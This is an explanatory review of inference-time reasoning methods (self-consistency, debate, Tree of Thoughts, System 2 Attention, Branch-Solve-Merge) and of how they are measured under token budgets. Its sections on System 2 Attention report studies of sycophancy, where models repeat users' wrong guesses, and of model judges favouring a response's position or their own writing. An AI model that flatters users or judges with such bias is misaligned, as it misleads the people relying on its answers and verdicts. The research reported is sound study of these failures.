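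| Least-to-most, with voting | splits the question into subquestions | mostly behind |
| Progressive hints | feeds earlier answers back as hints | weakest of the three chain-of-thought variants |
| Tree of Thoughts | proposes several next steps, rates them and keeps the best | far ahead on the Game of 24 with GPT-4 |

Some of these differences are too small to trust, since with 100 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is five percentage points. But self-consistency also did well on other models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-70B-chat, though a different prompting style scored higher for some combinations of model and dataset.

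How cost is measured can change which method ranks higher. Wang, Jain and colleagues showed this with a strategy that produces four responses in each query. It seemed to beat self-consistency when they counted queries, but never did when they counted tokens. They recommended counting input and output tokens together, which penalises debate heavily because every agent rereads the others' text in each round. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) instead matches systems only on tokens written. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a team limited by total tokens would use most of its limit on duplicated prompts. Total tokens are suited to comparing price, and written tokens to comparing how much sequential computation each system had.

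Unlike independent samples, the answers in a debate also became less varied from round to round, because each agent based its next answer on what the others had written. The group could therefore settle on a shared mistake.

### Models judging their own answers

Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts depend on a model recognising its own errors. *Reasoning in Token Economies* tested this ability by asking GPT-4 whether each proposed answer was correct, yes or no. The last column below, calculated from the other three, shows the score a judge would get by approving every answer.

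| Dataset | Right answers approved (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | All verdicts correct (%) | Approving everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 15.6 | 93.7 | 93 |
| MATH | 91.1 | 46.1 | 70.7 | 55 |
| TheoremQA | 94.5 | 23.2 | 54.7 | 44 |
| HotpotQA | 99.4 | 2.9 | 67.5 | 67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 98.7 | 6.0 | 90.1 | 91 |

GPT-4 judged nearly every answer correct, so its 93.7% accuracy on GSM8K mostly reflects how many of the answers were right to begin with. MATH, a set of harder competition problems, was the only benchmark where its judgments helped much in telling right answers from wrong ones. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, rejecting every answer would have been about as accurate as GPT-4's judgments.

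The same weakness explains Reflexion's poor results. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when it used an oracle, a program that has access to the right answer and signals when to stop. When GPT-4 was the evaluator instead, Reflexion did only slightly better than with random verdicts. An experiment that uses the oracle therefore gives the method information that a user would not have.

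### Two benchmarks from 2025

Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Inference-time Computation of LLM Reasoning*, compared six methods on eight tasks under what they describe as a fixed token budget, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Self-consistency had the highest score in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and was within 2.4 points of the best method in the other 8. Its clearest lead was on MATH with Qwen, where it scored 70.2% and the next best method scored 63.0%.

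The methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly revises its answer, used 287 tokens on one Llama task where self-consistency used 1,077, so its low scores partly reflect less computation. The comparison instead favors Best-of-N, which uses a separate reward model to pick one of several candidates. Its token counts are identical to those of self-consistency on most tasks, which suggests that they leave out the reward model's computation.

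Liu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing among 32 candidates. On MATH, Llama got 58.4% with a majority vote and 40.6% with a random choice. When the model rated the final answers itself, it got 39.2%, slightly worse than random choice. They found that changing the sampling temperature shifted accuracy by roughly two to five points, as much as many of the gains reported for new methods, so a fair comparison has to tune the baseline too.

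Results are less uniform on Sys2Bench, a benchmark of eleven reasoning and planning tasks. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) used it to compare a single chain, a vote among five chains, and two search methods, Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning as Planning (RAP). In RAP, the model proposes actions and predicts the state each would lead to, so that a search program can look ahead. They did not match budgets, but they counted tokens for Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks. In Blocksworld, the model has to plan a series of moves to rearrange a stack of blocks. In the Game of 24, it has to write an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24.

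| Method | Blocksworld (%) | Tokens (thousands) | Game of 24 (%) | Tokens (thousands) | GSM8K (%) | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 3.5 | 32 | 6.0 | 8 | 79.8 | 19 |
| Five votes | 4.5 | 170 | 6.0 | 40 | 86.7 | 240 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 13.9 | 1,100 | 1.0 | 36,000 | 60.0 | 4,400 |
| RAP | 46.8 | 490 | 1.0 | 15,000 | 87.3 | 9,900 |

On GSM8K, RAP used about 40 times as many tokens as voting and scored 0.6 points higher. On Blocksworld, it used about as many tokens as fifteen single chains and solved ten times as many problems as voting over five chains. Voting over fifteen chains would hardly have closed that gap, because a single chain succeeded only 3.5% of the time.

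### Equal-budget tests in 2026

Most of the newer comparisons match budgets more carefully, and most agree with the 2024 result. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that seven methods generated, including critiques and debate turns, and gave repeated sampling the same number. No method reliably beat repeated sampling on two mathematics benchmarks, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Asking the smallest model to choose the best of its own eight samples was 8.0 and 11.3 points worse than counting votes, but the gap fell to 2.0 and 1.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. At that size, two methods that rewrite answers, Self-Refine and a forced version of Reflexion, were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind.

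Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested debate on 23 open models, with three agents over three rounds against nine votes.

| Task | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Nine votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate did better than a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine answers on any of them, and it processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Teams of different models did no better, scoring about one point below votes drawn from the same models. Ferreira and colleagues also found that some debate transcripts had grown too long for the models to read in full, which had lowered debate's scores. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with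 it.

Three other papers measure how much debate contributes. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well as debating agents on a hard subset of MMLU. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found only a slight average advantage for debate over voting, because debate's many wins and losses nearly cancelled out. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) measured differences ranging from −0.40 to +0.67 points across six budget settings, all within their margins of uncertainty.

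A fixed budget can also go into one long chain instead of several short ones. *Think More or Read More?* found that several agents beat one long chain on GSM8K by 4.9 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 9.9 points with Falcon3-7B, and that voting gave the same advantage without the agents exchanging messages. These models stopped improving after about 275 tokens of reasoning, so a single chain could not benefit from a larger budget.

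Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, got the opposite result. On questions that require combining several facts, they compared a single agent with five designs that split the same reasoning budget among several agents. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, debate 38.8%, a sequence of agents passing messages 37.9%, and an ensemble in which a judge chose among independent answers 33.3%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and all the designs were within a point of it except two that split the question into steps or subtasks. The two results may both hold if a chain first needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning. Splitting the budget would then lower accuracy until the point where a longer chain no longer helps, after which more chains may help.

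Tran and Kiela support their result with a theorem, the data processing inequality. If agents pass on messages M that they derive from the full context C, then M cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The inequality limits what an ideal predictor could do, but real models are also limited by computation. A chain of thought adds no information about the answer that was not already in the question and the model, yet it can raise accuracy a great deal. The inequality alone therefore cannot show that a single agent will win, so the argument depends on the experiments. These have a weakness too, because their token budgets were only upper limits. On one set of questions with a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 tokens as a single agent and about twice as many in the sequential design. This makes the single agent's performance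 more impressive, but it also means the two designs were not compared at equal computation.

All of these tests use questions with short answers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also covered agents that act through tools, in 260 configurations with standardised prompts, tools and computation. Coordination between agents helped less when a single agent was already strong, and its overhead appeared to hurt performance on tasks that relied heavily on tools.

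### Where structure beats voting

Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 is the clearest win for a structured method. *Reasoning in Token Economies* reports that GPT-4's top answer was right on 74% of puzzles with Tree of Thoughts and on 17% with 100 sampled chains. Voting works poorly for this game because a puzzle can have several correct expressions, which split the vote. But even if a puzzle counts as solved when any of the 100 chains is right, sampling solves only 56%, compared with 76% for Tree of Thoughts.

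The advantage depends on rating partial solutions accurately. After two operations, only two numbers remain, and a capable model can often determine whether they can still make 24. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's ratings with random ones, the search solved only 4% of puzzles. With GPT-4 proposing steps and the cheaper GPT-3.5 rating them, it still solved 72%, and the cost for 100 puzzles fell from $159.87 to $33.53. The choice of model for proposing steps mattered more, since the search solved 38% with GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 rating.

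Parashar and colleagues found the same dependence on the model. Llama 3.1 405B solved 69% of Game of 24 puzzles with Tree of Thoughts and 6% by voting among five answers, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version did worse with the search than without it. On Blocksworld, however, the larger model scored 19.9% with Tree of Thoughts and 52.1% with voting. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 99.2% of the Blocksworld problems from a plain prompt, without a search program.

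When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a sequence of agents did better than a single agent, but at 30% the single agent was still ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

Voting is also hard to apply to tasks such as story writing, where no two outputs match. But when Branch-Solve-Merge is used to compare chatbot responses, only a few verdicts are possible, so voting over an equal number of samples is a usable baseline.

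## System 2 Attention: rewriting the question before answering it

System 2 Attention rewrites the question before the model answers it. Sampling and voting leave the question unchanged, so if it contains a misleading sentence, every chain starts with that sentence in the prompt. The vote then returns the most common answer, even if the misleading sentence made it common.

### How irrelevant text reaches the answer

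Weston and Sukhbaatar illustrated the problem with a question about the birthplace of Sam Liccardo, then the mayor of San Jose. They put two sentences about Saratoga, a Californian city with many parks, before the question. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat all answered Saratoga. When the added text was four sentences about Sunnyvale instead, all three answered Sunnyvale. The added text must have changed their answers, since Liccardo can't have been born in both cities.

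Language models learn to predict the next token, and in ordinary text a name that has appeared once often appears again. A model therefore learns to draw on earlier names when predicting a name. When it is about to write a city's name, the key of "Saratoga" matches the query at that position well, so "Saratoga" receives a large attention weight, which raises its score as the next token.

A small rise in a wrong answer's score can change the output. Suppose there are only two candidate cities, the right one with a score of 2.0 and the wrong one with a score of 1.0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If mentioning the wrong city in the prompt adds 1.5 to its score, the probabilities become 38% and 62%, and greedy decoding picks the wrong city.

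Repetition strengthens the effect, and the Sunnyvale text contains the city's name four times. But its last sentence, that many notable people are born in Sunnyvale, is weak evidence about a birthplace, so the text isn't entirely irrelevant.

Weston and Sukhbaatar argue that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with an opinion the user has stated, has the same cause. They think a model repeats the user's guess because the guess is in the prompt, so there is no need to suppose that the model wants approval. Later measurements of attention fit this account. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model easy counting questions with irrelevant numbers added, and the model attended far more to the irrelevant tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that certain parts of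 the attention mechanism put more weight on a user's disagreement just before the model gives a second answer. Both results are correlations. Copying also can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, changed models' answers with strings of random letters, which contained almost nothing a model could copy into an answer.

### The two calls

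The first call places the user's text x inside a prompt P, which tells the model what to keep. The second call answers the result:

x′ = LLM(P(x))

y = LLM(x′)

For questions that contain opinions, the prompt P instructs the model to extract the part of the text that is unbiased and not the user's opinion, and to return it under two labels, one for the context and one for the question. Weston and Sukhbaatar separated the two because some models otherwise had trouble copying all the context they needed. The second call adds the line "Answer in an unbiased way." For math problems, P instructs the model to extract the part that is "related and useful", and the second call instructs it to give a solution and a final number. So in each test, the researchers knew what kind of distraction to expect and wrote the prompt to match.

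Deleting a distracting sentence protects only the second call, which answers the question. The first call, which rewrites the text, still reads all of it with ordinary attention, so a distractor can affect the rewrite too. The method therefore rests on the assumption that a model can recognize an irrelevant sentence more reliably than it can ignore one while working on something else.

In the candy problem, Megan has 5 pieces, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10. The first call dropped the sentence about Max's 1,000 extra books, copied the rest and restated the question of how many pieces of candy Mary has in total. Using only this text, the second call calculated 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 + 10 = 25.

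Given the original text, the same model wrote 1,000 + 3x + 10 = 3(5) + 10. The left side was supposed to be Max's candy, although Max only has books. The equation correctly simplifies to 3x = −985, and a negative amount of candy might have exposed the mistake. But the model wrote 3x = 985, divided by 3 and answered 328. The sentence about Max explains the meaningless equation but not the wrong sign. The rewritten problem needed no equation, so the model avoided the sign error without being any better at algebra.

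### Three experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-chat

The first and third experiments use SycophancyEval, a 2023 test set by Sharma and colleagues. In the first, each prompt contains a trivia question and a comment in which the user suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one, or doubts the right one. The comment always ends with "but I'm really not sure". In one prompt, the user guesses that the actor who performs with the band Dogstar is Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2 repeated the guess and added that Depp had been a member since the band formed. After the first call removed the guess, the model answered Keanu Reeves.

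On 200 prompts, the model got 62.8% right from the original text and 80.3% right with System 2 Attention. When Weston and Sukhbaatar removed the comments by hand, the model got 82.0% right, so the method recovered 17.5 of the 19.2 points lost to the comments. At this sample size, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is almost three points. The gain is much too large to be due to chance, but the remaining 1.7-point gap could be.

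GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 5 with the correct answer for reference, which makes this a fairly safe use of a model judge. Only a 5 counted as correct, so an answer that named the right person but included a false detail could score 4 and count as wrong. The percentages therefore also reflect errors in details other than the name.

The second experiment used GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues built in 2023 from 100 GSM8K problems by adding one irrelevant sentence before the final question. System 2 Attention raised accuracy by about 12 points when the added sentence was random, and from 51.7% to 61.3% when it was on the same topic as the problem. These results are averaged over three random seeds, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't make up for having only 100 underlying problems. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant parts did not consistently improve accuracy.

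In this test, LLaMA-2 wrote out its steps both with and without the rewriting, so the ten-point gain is an improvement over chain of thought alone. Writing out steps isn't enough to prevent errors from a distractor, because a model can include the distractor in its reasoning.

In the third experiment, the user quotes an argument, asks for a brief comment, and mentions liking it, disliking it, having written it or not having written it. GPT-4 rated the sentiment S of each response from −5 (negative) to 5 (positive), and Weston and Sukhbaatar defined objectivity as

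objectivity = 5 − |S|

so a neutral response scores 5. The average was 2.23 with the original prompts, 3.0 with the user's remark removed by hand, and 3.82 with System 2 Attention. GPT-4 also rated overall quality, which hardly differed (4.7, 4.6 and 4.6 out of 5).

Weston and Sukhbaatar report this as a 57.4% increase in objectivity. The score started at 2.23, which is 2.77 below the maximum, and rose by 1.59. The 57.4% is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed (1.59 / 2.77). Relative to the starting score, the increase is 71% (1.59 / 2.23).

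A bad argument deserves a negative comment, so a neutral tone doesn't always mean a fair judgment. Oddly, the method also did better than the prompts from which the researchers had removed the remark by hand. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the rewriting also removes slanted language from the quoted argument. One of their examples points to a less welcome reason, which is that the second call may be answering a different question. The user had asked for a comment on an argument that mocks an environmentalist's claims about renewable energy. The rewritten version instead asked about the limitations of renewable energy and whether relying on it alone is realistic, which has a slant of its own.

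### Which part of the method produced the gain?

On the trivia questions, Weston and Sukhbaatar also tested simpler methods and variants of their own.

| What the answering call receives | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.8 |
| Original prompt and an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7 |
| Original prompt and the rewritten version | 74.5 |
| Rewritten version only, with the instruction | 80.3 |
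| Question with the comment removed by hand | 82.0 |

Adding one line of instruction produced about half the gain, 8.9 of 17.5 points, without a second call. The full method includes the same line, so part of its gain could come from clearer instructions. But when the researchers left the line out of the second call, accuracy was only slightly lower. Either the instruction or the rewriting can produce much of the gain, but the rewriting produces more of it.

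The most informative variant keeps the original prompt next to the rewritten version. The model still writes x′, and the second call processes more text than in the standard method. If extra computation explained the gain, this variant should do at least as well, but it scored 5.8 points lower. The standard method's improvement over its rivals therefore seems to depend on removing the opinion. The evidence is tentative because this variant's prompt is also worded differently, and a difference of 5.8 points on 200 prompts is not far outside the range of chance.

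Adding "Let's think step by step" to the original prompt gave worse results. Trivia questions mostly require recalling a fact, so reasoning in steps helps little, and the user's guess is still in the prompt while the model writes those steps.

Weston and Sukhbaatar did not compare their method with a vote among several answers. Voting probably would not have matched it on this task. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model got only 38% right even with the instruction to be unbiased. If most of its samples on such a question repeat the suggestion, the majority answer will be wrong too. On the math problems, where wrong answers can scatter over many numbers, a vote among two or three chains could have done better with the same amount of compute.

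### What rewriting can lose

The first call can also lose relevant text. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem, but didn't measure how often. The variant that keeps the original text protects against such losses, but it also keeps the distracting text.

A user's opinion can also be useful. When the user suggested the right answer, the original prompt did better than the question alone, and System 2 Attention lost that advantage. With the simple instruction, the model got 92% right after a correct suggestion and 38% after a wrong one, while System 2 Attention got roughly 80% in both cases. By these figures, the instruction alone would be better if users' suggestions were right more than about 78% of the time, since 0.78 × 92 + 0.22 × 38 is about 80. Two of the three kinds of comment in the test pointed away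 from the right answer, which favors a method that removes comments.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off inside the network. Removing a tiny set of weights made open models much less sycophantic, but also made them accept fewer corrections from reliable sources. A method that deletes opinions has to distinguish corrections from guesses, but the only criterion in Weston and Sukhbaatar's prompt is whether something is the user's opinion.

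Their comments also came from fixed templates and always expressed doubt. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions and found that the wording of an opinion strongly affected whether models followed it. They followed it most readily when the user presented it as shared with the model, as in "we think", and least readily when the user attributed it to another AI. A model's overall tendency to follow opinions was separate from its sensitivity to their wording. A test with one kind of wording therefore can't show how well a remedy works in general.

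The extra computation depends on how much text the first call keeps. For a trivia question, it writes a line or two. For a question about a 5,000-token document that is mostly relevant, it has to write several thousand tokens, one after another, before the answer can begin. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest having the model list only the parts to delete, or refer to labeled sections without copying them, but they didn't test either. A related method, Rephrase and Respond, has a model expand a question to make it clearer, whereas System 2 Attention mainly removes text.

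### Newer models and harder distractors

All of these System 2 Attention results come from LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. GSM-IC has since become too easy to be a very useful test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) selected GSM-IC's hardest distractors, which had matching topics, similar roles and plausible numbers. On these problems, the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned.

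The researchers then built a task that did cause errors. Each prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on the probability version. In their written reasoning, models would consider the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant numbers and try to use everything in the prompt, which may be why longer chains did harm.

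The largest drop, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractors, may not mean that longer reasoning caused the errors. Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length, and a model that is already confused may write more. In the other setup, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, which gives better evidence about cause. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, but DeepSeek-R1 showed no such decline on this task when they specified the amount.

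Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using eleven datasets that covered document questions, reasoning, tool use and alignment. To each they added either random material or a "hard" distractor, which a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Their summary score is the harmonic mean, which a single very low result can pull down sharply. The last two columns below give the ordinary average of the same eleven scores.

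| Model | Harmonic mean, clean | Harmonic mean, hard distractor | Ordinary average, clean | Ordinary average, hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 80.2 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 75.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 26.8 |

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure is for the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row, and it depends heavily on one tool-use score that fell from 10.2 to 0.8. By the ordinary average, the same model lost 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29%. These losses are still large but vary widely between tasks. With hard distractors, Gemini fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics and from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of multi-document questions. A math problem contains all the information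 needed to solve it, but in the document questions, a false document can look just like a source the model is supposed to use.

Meaningless filler does less damage. Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions, and the average score of OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with reasoning switched off, changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But that average combined gains on some questions with losses on others. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, scores on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points for gpt-5.5 and 26 for gpt-5.4, after a correction for chance. A chain-of-thought prompt reduced the loss in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points for gpt-4.1. This is the opposite of what Weston and Sukhbaatar found for "Let's think step by step", perhaps because invented words don't suggest a particular wrong answer that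 the written steps could pick up.

Irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In another Qwen model, most of the shortening came after it had found a first answer, when it would otherwise have kept checking. Lee and colleagues found that distractors resembling the question made reasoning longer and also lowered accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because a model quickly dismisses Shakespeare but checks less afterwards, whereas it uses tokens trying to work with a distractor that looks relevant.

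Users' opinions also remain a problem. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, they swayed all 14 models, although larger models adopted incorrect opinions less often. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a user's incorrect belief led all three models to give some wrong answers. With reasoning on, models moved less often from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more often from an uncertain answer to the user's incorrect one.

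### Does removing text help newer models?

Rodionov and colleagues ran an experiment much like the comparison between keeping and discarding the original prompt. They took reasoning that models had written with the Shakespeare text in context, added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, and let it continue with the text either kept or removed.

| Model | Shakespeare present, no extra check (%) | Extra check, text kept (%) | Extra check, text removed (%) | Never present (%) |
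|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

Removing the text helped both models, but Qwen's gain over keeping it was under one point on 400 problems, too little to rely on. Qwen also stayed five points below its score when no Shakespeare was added, so removing a distraction halfway through the reasoning may be too late. System 2 Attention removes it before the reasoning starts. But the model has to work out which text to delete, whereas Rodionov and colleagues already knew.

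That may be the harder part. Lee and colleagues tried three methods in which a language model refines its prompt or keeps organized notes, and found little improvement under any kind of distraction. The methods often left in some irrelevant material and sometimes removed information the task needed. None of them is System 2 Attention, but they also rely on a model to sort the text, and they failed in the way Weston and Sukhbaatar had warned about.

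Lee and colleagues got better results with training. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on hard distractors from 24.6 to 31.5. An additional reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information during the reasoning raised it to 33.4. The model thus learned to do something like the first call of System 2 Attention inside its own chain of thought, with the original text still in its context. However, most of the gain, 6.9 of 8.8 points, came from rewarding correct answers.

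Recent work has also used training to reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) compares its method with three earlier remedies, but not with System 2 Attention. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, does select context, for questions that require combining several facts. One version of the pipeline summarizes the supplied passages, and another keeps only the sentences that most influence the model's output, as estimated from its gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input). Filtering copies sentences unchanged, so it can't turn a request for comment into a different question. But it can keep irrelevant sentences if they influence the output. The sentences about Saratoga changed the answers of three models, so a filter based on influence could easily keep them.

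## Branch-Solve-Merge: splitting a task into parallel parts

System 2 Attention removes irrelevant text from the prompt, but the model still answers the whole question in one call. Some tasks have several requirements, such as deciding which of two chatbot responses is better or writing a story that includes ten given words. Branch-Solve-Merge handles these requirements in separate calls.

### Three prompts and a short program

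Saha and colleagues built the method from three modules. Each is a prompt template for the same model, and an ordinary program passes text from one to the next. For judging, the inputs are a user's question q and two responses, A and B:

branch(q) → c₁, …, c_k

solve(q, A, B, c_i) → (a_i, b_i)

merge(a₁, b₁, …, a_k, b_k) → A, B or tie

The branch module writes a list of criteria, each with a short description. Its prompt allows up to five, and the model chooses the criteria and their number k, so nobody has to write a scoring guide for each kind of question. With the same prompt, LLaMA-2-70B-chat listed criteria such as clarity and creativity for writing questions, and correctness and time efficiency for programming questions.

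The solve module scores each response from 1 to 5 on one criterion and explains the score, with an instruction to ignore everything else. The merge module adds up each response's scores and picks the response with the higher total. Saha and colleagues also wrote a merge prompt that lets the model weigh the evaluations itself, but addition worked well and they used it for all their judging results.

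One example in the paper is a question about a trip to Hawaii. The model's criteria included clarity and relevance, and it described relevance partly as how well a response covered the must-see attractions. It ultimately judged response B better. To see how the scores combine, suppose A gets 4, 4 and 3 on three criteria and B gets 5, 4 and 4 (invented scores). The totals are 11 and 13, so B wins the first run.

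The program then repeats the procedure with B shown first, because a judge may favor a response for its position. If B wins again, the final verdict is B. Otherwise, the program declares a tie.

With five criteria, each run needs one branch call and five solve calls. The method runs once for each order of the two responses, so a verdict takes 2 × (1 + 5) = 12 calls. It would take 14 if a model did the merging. A direct judge, which also checks both orders, needs two. The second branch call is redundant, since it has the same prompt as the first and greedy decoding should produce the same list of criteria. The solve calls can run in parallel, but each one has to process both responses again. Researchers later trained a model to give the method's verdicts without the extra calls.

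### Agreement with human judges

A model judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses. Developers use model judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, but a judge's choice may be biased toward the response in a particular position, the longer response or one it wrote itself.

Saha and colleagues tested Branch-Solve-Merge on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, with responses from six models and about 3,000 votes from human experts. Agreement is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the human vote, and choosing at random among A, B and tie would give about 0.33. Position bias is the share of verdicts that change when the two responses swap places. The results below are for writing questions, with LLaMA-2-70B-chat as the judge.

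| Method | Agreement | Position bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.43 | 51.7 |
| Direct scores for both responses | 0.45 | 30.0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 0.43 | 43.0 |
| Self-consistency | 0.52 | 35.7 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3 |

Self-consistency is the most important baseline, because voting alone can raise accuracy. It sampled one evaluation for each Branch-Solve-Merge criterion, so with five criteria it made 10 calls and Branch-Solve-Merge made 12. Self-consistency gained 9 of the 12 points that Branch-Solve-Merge gained over a direct verdict. The remaining three points are weak evidence for splitting the task, because each category has only 300 comparisons, which gives a standard error of almost three points, and those comparisons come from just ten questions. The difference in position bias is much too large to be due to chance.

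Plan-and-Solve also has the model list criteria, but then applies them all in a single call. It scored 12 points lower than Branch-Solve-Merge. Saha and colleagues attribute the gap to solving the sub-problems independently, but it could also be due to Branch-Solve-Merge making five evaluations where Plan-and-Solve made one. The baselines did not include a vote over five Plan-and-Solve evaluations, which would have separated the two explanations.

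The gain in agreement also depends on how one counts the human votes. It is 12 points when each vote is counted separately, but 5 points (from 0.48 to 0.53) when the majority vote for each comparison is the standard.

### Why did agreement rise?

Every method in the table returns a tie when its two verdicts disagree. A direct judge that changes its verdict in 52% of cases therefore declares a tie at least that often, whether or not people saw the responses as equal. A more consistent judge can agree with people more often simply because it produces fewer such ties.

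The other categories fit this explanation. In the table below, the judge is again LLaMA-2-70B-chat, except in the fourth column. For coding, math and reasoning questions, the judge's prompt also included an answer written by GPT-4.

| Questions | Agreement, direct | Agreement, Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreement, GPT-4 direct | Position bias, direct (%) | Position bias, Branch-Solve-Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
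| STEM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 59.3 | 10.3 |
| Humanities | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Extraction | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70.7 | 31.3 |
| Coding | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 52.3 | 25.7 |
| Writing | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 51.7 | 17.3 |
| Math | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 45.7 | 17.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 38.0 | 20.3 |
| Roleplay | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 29.7 | 11.0 |

The abstract's headline gain of 26 points is the STEM result, the largest of the eight. Agreement generally rose most where position bias fell most. (The extraction result may be too high, since the figures for the two parts of each question, 0.55 and 0.44, average to about 0.50.)

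More consistent verdicts don't fully explain the gain in agreement. On writing questions, just asking the judge for two scores cut position bias by 22 points, almost two-thirds of the full method's reduction, but raised agreement by only two points. This may be because a judge counts as consistent when it gives both responses the same score in both orders, even though its verdict is still a tie.

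Adding up scores from several criteria can make a judge's verdict more consistent. Suppose response A is better than response B by an average of d points per criterion, and the judge adds b undeserved points to whichever response comes first. Over k criteria, A leads by k(d + b) when it comes first and k(d − b) when it comes second, plus the judge's other errors. Errors that vary between criteria partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly than k. But the first response gets the extra b points on every criterion, so if b is larger than d, the verdict changes with the order however many criteria there are.

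The data are consistent with errors cancelling out. When Saha and colleagues raised the maximum number of criteria from two to five on 100 writing comparisons, position bias fell from 22% to 12%, while agreement stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. Averaging five sampled evaluations per criterion reduced position bias by another two points but did not improve agreement. They did not include a baseline that averages several overall scores, which would have shown whether the criteria have to differ.

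Stronger judges gained less. With GPT-4, agreement on writing questions rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and position bias fell only from 17.3% to 17.0%. Where GPT-4 had written one of the two responses itself, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.54. Saha and colleagues present this as a reduction in a model's bias towards its own writing, though they acknowledge that they did not measure that bias directly. GPT-4 gained the same 0.03 on all writing questions, so the result isn't evidence that the method specifically reduces self-preference.

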